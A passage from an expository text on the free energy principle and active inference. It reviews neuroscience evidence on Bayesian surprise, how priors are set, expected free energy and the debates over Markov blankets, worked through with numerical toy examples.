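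The account predicts that a repeated observation produces less Bayesian surprise. If the cat stays put and the listener hears a second sound that again suggests 5 metres, the surprise falls from 1.68 nats to 0.15. *Modeling the arousal potential* describes habituation to novel stimuli in the same way.

#### Looking for belief change in the brain

In most experiments, improbable events are also the informative ones, so it is hard to tell whether the brain is responding to the improbability or to the information. O’Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013) separated the two with an eye-movement task in *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update*. Seventeen people looked as quickly as they could at dots that appeared on a circle. The dots clustered around one position for 10 to 20 trials, then the cluster jumped and the dots changed colour. A quarter of the trials were "one-offs", grey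 dots at random positions, and the experimenters told participants that these did not help predict later dots.

Participants seem to have followed the instruction. Their gaze reached the target in 408 milliseconds on trials just after a grey dot, compared with 402 on ordinary trials. They were slower to look at both kinds of unexpected dot, but they looked longer only at the first dot of a new cluster.

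O'Reilly and colleagues used an ideal Bayesian learner to estimate surprise and belief change on each trial, then compared these estimates with brain scans. Surprise correlated with activity in the posterior parietal cortex, which was also more active on trials with slow eye movements. Belief change correlated with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe.

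Linking this result to free energy calls for caution for two reasons. First, O'Reilly and colleagues computed the KL divergence between predictions of where dots would appear, made before and after each dot. The KL penalty in F compares beliefs about hidden causes, here the centre and spread of the cluster, and is never smaller than the divergence between the predictions. Second, the change of colour told participants exactly when to start again. Cingulate activity rose only on the first trial of a run, so it could reflect either a signal to start afresh or how much beliefs changed.

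In *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and Dolan (2016) asked 27 people to work out whether sounds or shapes were currently predicting monetary wins and losses. Each sound and shape was either "good" or "bad", and the type in force predicted the outcome 90% of the time. In half the trials both cues were good or both were bad, so the outcome could not show which type was in force.

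| Trial, for someone who is undecided | Surprise | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Good sound, bad shape, then a win | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Both cues good, then a loss | 2.30 | 0 |

Here the less surprising outcome is the one that changes beliefs. Bayesian surprise was associated with activity in parts of the midbrain that are rich in dopamine neurons. Ordinary surprise was associated with activity in the pre-supplementary motor area and the dorsal anterior cingulate, which O'Reilly and colleagues had linked to belief change. People who tracked the rule better showed weaker midbrain effects (a correlation of −0.44), which would not be expected if more signal simply meant more learning.

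Studies disagree about the role of the dorsal anterior cingulate. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* cites two imaging studies that link the region to updating, and one that links it to surprise and found no region that responded to updating alone. It suggests that updating and deciding not to update might involve overlapping processes in some tasks. In O'Reilly's task, participants could easily dismiss a grey dot because of its colour. When people have only the unusual value itself to go on, they have to work out whether it is a fluke, and may use much the same processes as they would for a real change. The imaging results are therefore decent evidence that brains respond differently to improbable and informative events, but they don't yet locate the KL penalty in the brain.

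#### Timing, confidence and the pupil

*Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning* compared several measures of surprise with electrical recordings of the brain's responses to sequences of touches. The earliest effect began about 70 milliseconds after a touch and matched "confidence-corrected surprise". A weaker effect between 140 and 180 milliseconds matched Bayesian surprise.

Confidence-corrected surprise compares an observer's current belief with the belief that someone with a flat prior would form from the observation alone. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) explains that Faraji and colleagues proposed it in 2018 because neither of the usual measures captures confidence explicitly. For the rustle, it is 1.09 nats for the listener with a prior of 0.2 for a cat and 1.81 for a more confident one with a prior of 0.02. Bayesian surprise instead falls from 0.38 to 0.10,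 because the more confident listener's belief changes less. The brain could compute confidence-corrected surprise before updating its belief, whereas Bayesian surprise requires the new belief, which is consistent with the order of the two effects.

Other recordings separate Bayesian surprise from ordinary surprise less clearly. *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding* reports that earlier work linked Bayesian surprise to one brain wave, the P3a, and ordinary surprise to a slightly later one, the P3b, but its own measure of surprise correlated with both waves.

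Pupil size is cheaper to measure. Zénon (2019), in *Eye pupil signals information gain*, proposed that pupils widen in proportion to the KL divergence from prior to posterior. Zénon cites a card game in which players bet on which of two cards, numbered from 1 to 10, would be higher. Every first card was equally likely, but a 10 settled the bet, a divergence of 0.69 nats, while a 5 left the odds nearly even, a divergence of less than 0.01 nats.

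O'Reilly and colleagues' earlier results were awkward for this proposal, because surprise widened the pupils but belief change went with relatively smaller pupils from about 0.7 to 1.2 seconds after the dot appeared. They found the same pattern in 18 people doing a version without eye movements or colour changes. Colizoli, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2026), in *Pupil dilation offers a time-window on prediction error*, tested the idea on two learning tasks, with 24 and 47 participants. The pupil response reflected belief change soon after feedback in both, but whether the pupils widened or narrowed depended on the task. Researchers therefore can't infer the size of a belief change from pupil size without knowing a good deal about the task.

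### Inborn and learned priors

All these measures depend on the prior that a person brings to the task. Some priors may be inborn. A shaded disc that is brighter at the top could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below, and people usually see a bump. Wayne Hershberger raised chicks in cages lit only from below, and they still interpreted shading as if the light came from above, which their own experience could hardly have taught them.

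Natural selection, though, favours priors that lead to more offspring, even if they are less accurate. A rabbit that overestimates the probability of a fox wastes some time running away, but one that underestimates it may be eaten. An inherited prior can therefore be wrong on average but still useful, unless the theory accounts for the harm from errors separately from beliefs.

Learning, by contrast, can bring the prior into line with what the system usually ends up believing. Call q_o the belief after observation o, and q̄ the average of these beliefs over all observations, each counted as often as it occurs. The logarithm of q_o/p is the logarithm of q_o/q̄ plus the logarithm of q̄/p, so averaging over beliefs and observations gives

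average of KL(q_o||p) = average of KL(q_o||q̄) + KL(q̄||p).

Only the last term depends on the prior p. So, with the beliefs held fixed, average free energy is lowest when p equals q̄, the average of the posteriors. The penalty then equals the information that observations carry about causes, and any penalty above that comes from having the wrong prior.

In a garden that rustles on 20% of nights, the listener assigns a cat a probability of 0.6 after a rustle and 0.1 after silence. The average posterior is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, which equals the prior, so the prior stays the same. If the garden rustles on 30% of nights, the average is 0.25. With 0.25 as the new prior, the average posterior becomes 0.29. Repeating the update moves the prior toward 0.4, where the predicted frequency of rustles matches the actual 30%.

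By the same argument, the best baseline for a Poisson neuron is its average firing rate. Often no prior of the permitted form equals the average of the posteriors. If beliefs fall into several clumps, a single Gaussian can't match them, so some designers of variational autoencoders use a mixture of posteriors as the prior.

The rule fits the prior to the system's beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the correct prior for a garden is 0.2, and the overconfident listener treats each rustle as two. This listener assigns the cat a probability of 0.9 after a rustle and 0.047 after silence, for an average of 0.218. Repeating the procedure moves the prior to about 0.23, where it stays. Consistency between a prior and its posteriors therefore does not show that either is accurate.

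### Priors from higher levels

In a hierarchy, the belief at one level supplies the prior for the level below, so a prior can change within moments. Friston and Parr illustrate the effect of higher-level hypotheses with a painting by the sixteenth-century artist Giuseppe Arcimboldo. Viewers interpret the same paint as a bowl of vegetables one way up and as a face the other way up.

The example of cats whose typical distance varies from night to night shows how this affects the penalty. A listener with a fixed prior expects any cat at 3 metres, with a variance of 2. Each cat heard at 5 metres adds a penalty of 1.44 nats for the changed belief about its distance, however many cats there are. If every cat sounds as if it is at 5 metres, a listener who also updates the typical distance has the same penalty of 1.44 nats for the first cat, but 0.85 for the second and 0.45 for the eleventh. Changing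 the belief about the typical distance adds its own penalty, which offsets part of this reduction but is counted only once for all the cats.

The higher level can also mislead. If the next cat really is at 3 metres, the listener who has adapted has further to move.

### When the penalty is too strong

Too much weight on the KL penalty can make a learning system stop using its sensory input. Engineers call this posterior collapse because the approximate posterior becomes equal to the prior for every input.

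A one-unit model shows how it happens. The hidden cause s has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation is θs plus noise of variance v, where θ is the strength of a connection. The weighted optimum derived earlier raises the likelihood to the power 1/b, and for Gaussian noise this is the same as multiplying the noise variance by b. Learning then tries to match the total variance of the observations, S, to the model's variance, θ² + bv. The best connection therefore has

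θ² = S − bv, or zero if bv is larger than S.

With S = 4 and v = 1, the results are:

| Weight on the penalty, b | θ² | Average KL penalty (nats) | Variance of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At a weight of 4 the connection is gone, so no stimulus can change the belief, whereas a strong enough stimulus can still overcome a confident prior. With several features, the ones that account for the least variance disappear first. The penalty is zero in a collapsed unit, so a low penalty can mean either that the input was predictable or that the unit has stopped representing anything.

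Collapse can be right even when the penalty has a weight of 1. If the observations vary no more than the noise does, there is nothing to represent, and free energy is lowest when the unit switches off. Collapse is a fault when the cause is worth representing. Early in training, a network's beliefs carry little information, so the decoder may learn to ignore them, and training then stops improving the encoder. The same fault can occur when the decoder is powerful enough to predict each part of an image from the neighbouring parts without using the hidden causes. To help prevent collapse, engineers often begin training with a small weight on the penalty and raise it gradually.

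### Are priors chosen to fit the data?

A sceptic can object that Bayesian models explain perception too easily, because the modeller can pick whichever prior gives the right answer. If someone gives a cat a probability of 0.9 after a rustle, a prior of 0.6 makes that answer optimal, and some other prior would do the same for almost any other answer. The modeller has less freedom when the same prior has to explain several judgements. A prior of 0.6 predicts an answer of 0.4 after silence, so someone who answers 0.1 doesn't have that prior, unless their likelihoods differ from the model's.

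A better answer is to measure the prior independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The clearest case is a study in which Ahna Girshick, Michael Landy and Eero Simoncelli asked people to compare the orientations of patterns with different amounts of visual noise. They worked out each person's prior from the errors and their variability, and found that it peaked at horizontal and vertical. They also measured the orientations of edges in photographs, without using the observers' data, and found a similar distribution.

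*Prior expectations about where other people are likely to direct their attention* uses a related strategy to model how people judge where someone else is looking. Its prior comes from an existing computer model of which parts of a scene attract the eye, based on contrast, faces and a bias towards the centre. The modellers didn't fit this prior to the participants' answers, so its influence on their judgements is stronger evidence than a fitted prior's would be.

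If the assumption that light comes from above is a prior, a change to it should carry over to other tasks, whereas a correction specific to one task would have no reason to. Wendy Adams and colleagues let people touch shaded shapes that felt as they would if the light came from a different angle. Afterwards, people interpreted shading as if the light direction had shifted, and the shift also affected their judgements in a different task, where they decided which side of an object was lighter in colour.

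The evidence for a prior favouring slow motion is weaker. People often judge low-contrast patterns to move more slowly than high-contrast ones, as they should if they expect slow motion and rely more on this expectation when the image is poor. Alan Stocker and Simoncelli estimated the prior from people's speed comparisons and found that it favoured slow speeds. Their method uses the variability of the judgements to constrain the likelihood, which is stricter than choosing a prior to match the bias, but the prior is still estimated from the behaviour it explains. Peter Thompson and colleagues also found that fast patterns can look faster at low contrast, which a prior favouring slow motion doesn't predict.

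Even a well-measured prior doesn't determine what people will perceive. In some orientation tasks, people's errors point away from horizontal and vertical, although those orientations are the most common. Wei and Stocker explain this by assuming that the brain devotes more resources to common orientations. Noise then spreads further on the side with fewer resources, which makes the likelihood lopsided and can push the estimate away from the peak of the prior. Their theory uses the measured frequencies to constrain the likelihood as well as the prior, so a modeller has fewer assumptions to choose.

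## Action, and priors that serve as preferences

Perception can lower free energy only to the level of surprise, but an organism can lower surprise itself by changing what it senses. Someone who feels cold can put on a coat, and the next signals from their skin will be more probable under their model. Active inference aims to explain perception and action with a single objective.

### Reflexes that fulfil predictions

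On this account, a movement begins with a false prediction. To reach for a cup, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm that is already extended. The prediction travels down to the spinal cord, where it meets signals from the muscles and joints, and a reflex contracts the muscles until the signals match the prediction. Kenny describes all action as reducible to reflexes of this sort. Motor reflexes fulfil predictions about the body's position, and autonomic reflexes, such as the release of a hormone, fulfil predictions about its internal state.

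Suppose a hand is at 0 centimetres and the brain predicts that it is at 10, with a precision of 4 for the prediction and 1 for the signals from the arm. The estimate of the hand's position settles at 8, the weighted average. At that point F is 40 nats, ignoring constants. This equals the surprise, so perception cannot reduce F further. The reflex then moves the hand to reduce the sensory error. The estimate rises as the hand advances, and both stop at 10, where the errors are zero.

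The discrepancy could also have gone away without any movement. If the prediction were an ordinary prior, learning would shift it towards the hand's actual position and the arm would stay still. Some predictions therefore have to resist the evidence until the body has moved to match them, which the theory attributes to their high precision. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark suggest that some predictions about the state of the body are precise from birth, that habits become precise through repetition, and that people take on other precise predictions from parents and peers. They see no fixed ranking among these, and give the example of a hunger striker, in whom an acquired prediction outweighs an innate one.

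*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) separates two roles of predictions. A generative model relates actions, hidden causes and observations, while a second distribution, written here as c(o), gives high probability to desired sensations, such as those of normal blood sugar. Writers on active inference usually call this second distribution the agent's prior preferences. Free energy alone is only a mathematical construct, so the biology has to come from assumptions such as the choice of desired sensations.

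### Scoring a plan

To choose between plans, an agent has to score observations that it hasn't made yet. The usual score is the expected free energy, G. For a plan π,

G(π) = −Σ q(o|π) ln c(o) − Σ q(o|π) KL(q(s|o, π)||q(s|π)), with both sums over every outcome o.

Here q(o|π) is the probability the agent gives each outcome if it follows the plan. The first sum is the expected mismatch with preferred outcomes, measured as the agent's average surprise if it had predicted what it prefers. The second is the expected information gain, which is how far, on average, the agent expects an outcome to move its beliefs about hidden causes. A change of belief raises F but lowers G, so an agent that minimises G looks for informative outcomes. The agent gives each plan a probability proportional to e^(−G).

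A traveller has preferences of 0.9 for a warm night and 0.1 for a cold one. Plan A is a heated inn, where the traveller is certain to be warm and learns nothing. Plan B is a mountain hut whose stove is as likely to be broken as working, and the traveller will learn which from the temperature during the night. The table also gives the scores for a traveller with weaker preferences, 0.6 and 0.4. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

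| Preference for warm | Plan | Expected mismatch | Expected information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A (inn) | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 | B (hut) | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| 0.6 | A (inn) | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 0.6 | B (hut) | 0.714 | 0.693 | 0.020 |

The first traveller favours the inn (probability 0.6), and the second favours the hut (probability 0.62). The two plans tie when the preference for warmth is 0.8.

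In *Reframing the expected free energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prove an identity that helps to explain why a traveller who prefers warmth to cold scores an even chance of freezing so well. G equals risk, the KL divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones, plus ambiguity, the average uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the hidden state were known. Neither plan has any ambiguity, because the stove determines the temperature, so G is just the divergence. A preference of 0.6 for warmth then works as a target of being warm on 60% of nights, and the hut's 50% is closer to that than the inn's 100%.

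### Why not sit in a dark room?

If organisms avoid surprise, why don't they find a dark, silent room and stay there? *The Problems with Prediction* treats this "dark room problem" as several related worries. The exchanges about it support this view, since each reply tends to address one worry and expose another.

The usual first reply to the dark-room objection is that a dark room is surprising for a creature that expects to eat. Suppose an animal's prior preferences assign probability 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. Staying in a room where it is certain to go hungry has an expected surprise of 2.30 nats, while a foraging trip that succeeds 70% of the time has one of 0.76, so the animal goes out.

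Sun and Firestone (2020) object, quoting the philosopher Colin Klein, that hunger in a dark room is itself perfectly predictable. Whether this defeats the reply depends on what the 0.9 stands for. If it were a prediction learned from experience, weeks in the room would teach the animal to expect hunger, and once the probability of hunger reached 0.9, starving would have a mismatch of only 0.105. The animal leaves only because its preferences don't learn in this way. That is a reasonable assumption about animals, but it means that the preference explains why the animal leaves, rather than the avoidance of surprise in general.

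A second reply, made by Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) in *Curious Inferences*, appeals to curiosity: minimising prediction error over the long term leads an agent to explore, and so to leave the room. The formula for G implies the same, because a room the agent already knows offers no information gain. But Sun and Firestone had already pointed to behaviour that is hard to describe as useful exploration. People dance, read poetry, give to charity and ride rollercoasters, sometimes for the thrill of not knowing what comes next. A third ride on the same rollercoaster teaches the rider very little. A modeller could add a preference for rollercoasters, but only after seeing that people like them.

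Van de Cruys and colleagues rely instead on what they call optimism. According to Sun and Firestone's summary in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, agents tend to predict full bellies and stable blood sugar, and when these predictions fail, they act to make them come true. But people also confidently predict things they don't want. A patient who is sure that the dentist's drill will hurt does nothing to bring the pain about. So confidence alone can't turn a prediction into a goal, and the theory needs a way to identify which predictions work as goals before the person acts. The list of sources in *Controlled Optimism* is a start, but it doesn't include a measurement.

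Klein objects that predictive processing, the wider family of theories that explain the mind by prediction error, has no place for desires, drives or reward signals. Reproducing the right behaviour would not be enough to answer this objection. Two theories of grammar can allow exactly the same sentences although only one describes what speakers do, and Klein thinks the same holds for theories of the brain. The brain has to work within tight limits of space, speed and energy. An animal facing a charging lion, for example, has little time to work out which of its predictions is failing.

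The simple form of the dark room objection fails, since an agent with ordinary preferences that minimises G will leave the room. But the replies succeed because the preferences explain most of the agent's behaviour, and the principle does not specify those preferences.

### Is a preference a probability?

Active inference models usually use priors over outcomes in place of a reward function, as *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* notes. Gershman points out that this assumes the utility of an outcome equals the logarithm of its prior probability. The assumption seems strange at first, because many probable things are bad. Someone born into poverty, for example, may be very likely to go without basic goods. The evolutionary defence is that ancestors who spent much of their time in harmful states left fewer descendants, so we may have inherited a belief that such states are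 improbable.

Gershman thinks the technical point holds whether or not this story is true. If a modeller can choose any probabilities that match the utilities, planning by free energy is Bayesian decision theory in another notation. Distinctive predictions could come from cases where probabilities and utilities don't match, or from differences in the algorithm or the neural machinery.

The information term may add another difference. In decision theory, information is worth having if it can improve a later choice, and Gershman notes that a taste for exploration then arises by itself in problems with several steps. But information about the stove can't help the traveller, because the inn is always warm and nothing learned at the hut could lead to a better night. A traveller who maximises expected utility would therefore choose the inn whenever warm is even slightly better than cold, while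 one who minimises G chooses the hut if the preference for warmth is below 0.8. To get the same choice, a decision theorist would have to count information as a reward in its own right. This is allowed, as Gershman observes, but utility then no longer depends only on outcomes.

The scale of the utilities matters too. If warmth has a utility of 1 and cold 0, the matching preference for warmth is e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and the traveller takes the hut. If both utilities double, the preference rises to 0.88 and the traveller takes the inn. Doubling every utility changes no choices in decision theory, but it can here because the information gain stays at 0.693 nats while the gap between the utilities of warmth and cold grows. The inn scores better only when that gap exceeds ln 4, about 1.39 nats. An experimenter could in principle test this by raising the stakes and checking whether people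 give up useless information at the predicted point.

### Does expected free energy follow from free energy?

The standard argument for G starts from the premise that organisms minimise free energy. An organism that expected to choose plans with high free energy would contradict that premise, so it must expect to choose plans with low free energy. Since it doesn't yet know what it will observe, it has to use an expected value of free energy.

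Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept the general idea but deny that G is the quantity it leads to. They keep the formula for F, put the preferences into the generative model and average over the observations that the plan is likely to produce. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, contains the logarithm of q(s|o), the belief after the observation. G has q(s|π), the belief before it, in the same place. The swap subtracts the expected information gain, so

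free energy of the future = G + expected information gain.

On their reading, G rewards exploration only because its definition subtracts an exploration term, and minimising free energy does not require that term. They also show that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on the expected mismatch, as F is on surprise. If inference is accurate, G is a lower bound on the expected mismatch, and an agent that seeks information pushes G further below it.

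"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" proposes replacing the expected free energy with the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence of the predicted distribution over future states and observations from the desired one. This quantity still rewards gaining information, and it becomes the ordinary variational free energy F once the observations arrive, so one objective can serve for both perception and planning.

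A third plan shows how these scores differ. Plan C is a hostel whose heating comes on at random on half of all nights, so that one night there teaches the traveller nothing. With a preference of 0.6 for warmth and exact inference, the scores are:

| Score | A (inn) | B (hut) | C (hostel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.511 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Expected free energy, G | 0.511 | 0.020 | 0.714 |
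| Free energy of the expected future | 0.511 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Millidge and colleagues say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, but in this example it gives the hut and the hostel the same score, although the traveller would learn something only at the hut. Their replacement contains an extra term that favours uncertain outcomes, so the traveller would choose the hostel over a warm inn despite learning nothing there. G is the only one of the three scores that separates the hut from the hostel, which is a good practical argument for using it but not a derivation of it.

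Champion and colleagues, working within active inference, find that its literature has no single definition of G. They compare four formulas that textbooks treat as versions of one quantity, and two ways of choosing which formula comes first.

| Starting definition | Derivation from a more basic assumption? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations, plus ambiguity | None so far | All four formulas, two of them as upper bounds |
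| Risk over hidden states, plus ambiguity | Yes, from the assumption that the agent reaches its preferred states | Two formulas, without the split into mismatch and information gain |

Of the two versions, only the one without a curiosity term has a justification. The other provides only a lower bound on a score, and minimising that bound need not reduce the score itself.

Champion and colleagues also find that preferences over observations and over states can contradict each other. In their example, one state produces the first outcome 60% of the time and the other produces it 40% of the time. Whatever mixture of states the agent prefers, the first outcome will occur between 40% and 60% of the time. A preference of 0.8 for that outcome would require "probabilities" of 2 and −1 for the two states. They stress that agents with only one kind of preference work perfectly well. The conflict arises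 when a modeller wants both kinds at once, or uses one formula to justify an agent built on another.

#### Other routes to the same score

*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) assumes that the agent's world settles into a steady state that matches its preferences. From this it derives a family of scores with an adjustable parameter. Setting the parameter to 0 gives KL control, an established engineering method that steers predicted states towards preferred ones, and setting it to 1 gives G. The paper uses the steady-state assumption to justify choosing 1. Millidge and colleagues respond that this only moves the question to why an agent should minimise that family of scores.

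*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) presents expected free energy, G, as a union of Bayesian decision theory and the theory of optimal experimental design, and takes its form from Friston's work on the statistics of whole paths through time. According to Champion and colleagues, the different formulas for G coincide in that work only for systems with almost no random fluctuation, where sensing is nearly free of uncertainty. Ambiguity is then close to zero, which excludes cases such as a traveller who can't see whether a stove works. Friston and colleagues still keep the ambiguity term in applications so that simulated agents will seek out unambiguous situations.

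A more recent approach rewrites G as ordinary free energy for an altered model. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, add "epistemic priors", which favour informative plans, and show that the free energy of the enlarged model equals the original free energy plus some entropy terms. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) sets out the same idea and classifies rival planning methods by the entropy terms each one adds. Nuijten and colleagues find that planning with G needs a further correction, which turns inference about what will probably happen into a search for the best policy. They tested agents in three simulated grid worlds with different kinds of uncertainty. Agents with all the corrections did well in all three, while agents missing some of them did not. Rewriting G this way makes it easier to compute and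 to compare with other methods, but it doesn't show that an agent must minimise G, because the epistemic priors are added in order to produce it.

Kenny does not use expected free energy (G). Kenny treats future states and observations as additional hidden variables, which the agent infers by the same mean-field method it uses for the present, minimising one KL divergence throughout. For perception, this divergence is F. For action, it differs by an entropy term from one possible version of G, though not one used in the active inference literature. Kenny concludes that active inference and the free energy principle are separable, so someone could accept this account of action and reject the general principle.

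### Aiming at the desired observations directly

If an agent's goal is to keep its body within its limits, it might do better without free energy. Moreno-Bote (2026) starts from the same account of homeostasis, in which an organism has a set of desired observations and should act to make them probable. The usual method maximises negative free energy, which is a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability. Moreno-Bote argues that maximising the probability itself, under the agent's own policy, suits the original problem better and gives a better solution.

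A bound can rank plans differently from the quantity it bounds. Suppose the traveller must choose between a barn, which is warm on 40% of nights, and a cottage, which is equally likely to be sound (warm on 90% of nights) or leaky (warm on 5%). The cottage is better, with a 47.5% chance of a warm night overall. But if the traveller scores each plan by the average logarithm of the chance of warmth, keeping even odds on whether the cottage is sound, the barn scores higher (−0.92 against −1.55) because the logarithm of 5% is so low.

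The error comes from the restriction on the belief. If the traveller could adjust q freely for the case of a warm night, q would shift to 0.95 for a sound cottage, the bound would become exact, and the cottage would score −0.74. Moreno-Bote's argument therefore matters most for agents that can't hold the exact posterior, which is the situation that led to variational methods. The direct objective has no separate reward for information either. An agent that follows it would explore only when what it learns makes the desired observations more probable later, as in decision theory.

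## From brains to anything that persists

The models of perception and action described so far assume an agent that already has a generative model. The broadest form of the free energy principle drops this assumption and holds that any system that stays distinct from its surroundings for some time, with or without a brain, behaves as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations.

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) divides the history of this claim into two phases. From 2006 Friston argued informally that organisms must avoid surprise and can do so by lowering free energy. From about 2013 he tried to derive the same conclusion from the equations that physicists use for systems subject to random disturbance.

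Much of the modelling work would survive if the derivation failed. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found several errors in the derivation, but they note that these don't affect models that simply assume an agent minimises free energy. Predictive coding is one such model. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, agree that such models don't depend entirely on the derivation, but say that they draw much of their "intellectual and rhetorical support" from it.

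### The argument applied to a hut

A stone hut is simple enough to check every step of the argument. Four temperatures describe it: the outside air (η), the outer face of the wall (s), the inner face (a) and the air in the room (μ). Each is a departure from its long-run average. Neighbouring layers exchange heat, each end of the chain also drifts back towards its average, and random disturbances of equal strength affect all four:

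change in η = s − 2η + noise

change in s = η − 2s + a + noise

change in a = s − 2a + μ + noise

change in μ = a − 2μ + noise

The argument covers any system of this general form, in which the present state sets a direction of change, the flow, and chance adds the rest. It assumes that the system settles into characteristic states. The hut's temperatures never stop fluctuating, but after a while the probability of each combination stops changing. If the noise has a variance of 2 per unit of time, the surprise of a combination is

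η² + s² + a² + μ² − ηs − sa − aμ + constant.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. The temperatures of the wall's two faces form a Markov blanket because the formula has no term that multiplies η by μ. Someone who knows both temperatures learns nothing more about the room from a reading taken outside. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not affect directly (here, the outer face), and active states, which the outside does not affect directly (the inner face).

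The flow then moves down the slope of surprise. For the outside air, that slope is 2η − s, and the flow is its negative. Other systems may also have a solenoidal flow, which circulates among equally probable states, as a marble can circle the side of a bowl without going up or down. The hut has no solenoidal flow, but organisms do, because they stay steady only by constantly taking in energy.

The last step is to interpret temperatures as beliefs. Suppose the sun has warmed the outer face to 6 degrees above its average. The most probable outside temperature is then 3 degrees above average, with a variance of 0.5, and the most probable room temperature is 2 degrees above average. The outside value is always 1.5 times the room value, whatever the temperature of the outer face, so a most probable room temperature of 2 can represent a Gaussian belief about the outside temperature, with mean 3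 and variance 0.5. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* defines the approximate posterior this way, which makes it equal to the exact one. Free energy then equals surprise, so when the room and the inner face move towards less surprising temperatures, they also reduce free energy. Under the free energy principle, this counts as the room inferring the outside temperature.

### A physical boundary need not be a Markov blanket

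Biehl and colleagues noticed that Friston's papers use two definitions of the blanket. In the 2013 version, the inside and the outside don't influence each other directly. In later versions, they are statistically independent given the blanket, a condition that neither implies nor follows from the first.

Suppose a heater built into a wall warms both a room and a yard, which have no effect on each other or on the heater. Both gain heat from it at rate 1 and lose heat at rate 1, with the same noise as in the hut. Given the heater's present temperature, the temperatures of the room and the yard still have a correlation of 0.2, which rises to 0.5 if the heater acts on them twice as strongly. Both hold heat from earlier, so an unexpectedly warm room suggests that the heater was hotter a while ago and that the yard is warm too. The heater separates the room from the yard physically but not statistically.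 Conversely, Biehl and colleagues built a system whose inside and outside do affect each other, and tuned the strength of that influence until the statistical dependence vanished.

Aguilera and colleagues asked how often all the conditions hold at the same time. They studied the simplest suitable systems, with linear equations and weak influences between the parts. The blanket is a fair approximation in these systems. With a tenth of the original influence, for example, the heater leaves a correlation of only 0.0025. But the derivation also requires that no solenoidal flow link the four groups of states, and this condition fails even for very weak influences unless each influence has an equal one in the opposite direction. The systems that remain are chains like the hut, in which the outside exchanges heat symmetrically with the outer face, the outer face with the inner face, and the inner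 face with the room.

Biehl and colleagues reached a similar result by another route. One later version assumes conditions under which sensory states cannot act directly on internal states, which makes it doubtful that they are senses. An organism's interactions with its surroundings are also far from symmetrical. For example, the inner and outer sides of a cell membrane differ, and the difference helps control what passes through. Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger or nonlinear influences to make these problems worse, but they leave it to others to establish this.

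Friston and his colleagues have since relaxed the requirement. *The free energy principle made simpler* allows solenoidal flow between active and internal states, and between external and sensory states, but not between the two pairs. Its definition of "sparse coupling" also excludes systems like the heater, in which two parts don't act on each other but remain statistically dependent. This repairs the logic, but what the 2013 paper presented as a consequence of having a boundary is now an extra assumption about the system.

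### Which state carries the belief

In the 2013 version, the belief depends on the actual internal state, so each room temperature would stand for some belief about the outside. Biehl and colleagues show that this fails in general, and the hut example illustrates why. The room's motion can be a descent on free energy only if the divergence between the belief and the posterior doesn't change with the room's temperature. Because the posterior depends only on the outer face, this condition can hold at every outer-face temperature only if the mean of the belief doesn't vary with the room's temperature. The equations can therefore hold even when the "belief" is absurd. For example, a fixed belief that the outside is always 100 degrees above average would satisfy the condition, but with the outer face at 6 and a variance of 0.5, it would be about 9,400 nats from the posterior.

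Later versions use the most probable internal state for a given blanket, as in the calculation for the hut. Biehl and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't apply to this version, but they regard it as a different theory because the belief is now a function of the blanket. When the outer face is at 6 degrees, the room temperature varies around 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.8. Reading the belief off a thermometer in the room would often give an outside temperature anywhere between 1.8 and 4.2. The outer face gives the correct value of 3 every time, so it is better to read the belief from there.

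Aguilera and colleagues found a related gap between free energy and motion. The derivation calculates the average flow for given blanket states and, in some papers, treats it as the rate at which the most probable state changes. With the outer face at 6, the most probable outside temperature is 3, and the average flow of the outside air is 6 − 2 × 3 = 0. If the sun warms the outer face to 8, the most probable temperature rises to 4, but the average flow stays at zero. In their simulations, the two quantities diverged even with very little noise, because small errors add up. For weak influences, the two agreed only if there was no noise and the agent observed its surroundings without affecting them.

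Friston, Da Costa and Parr had already moved to a weaker claim in 2021, that the inference appears only on average, just as a typical brain response emerges from many repetitions of a stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues answer that such an average can mislead. In one of their examples, a system spirals in towards a resting point while its average flow points away from it. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most probable state moves, but argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret the slopes and minima of surprise and free energy.

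*The free energy principle made simpler* separates two motions, a fast return towards the most probable state and a slower movement of that state as the senses change. This account is clearer, but it describes a system well only if the return is much faster than the movement. The hut's room, for example, would follow a gradual change in the weather closely but lag behind a sudden one.

### Blankets over whole histories

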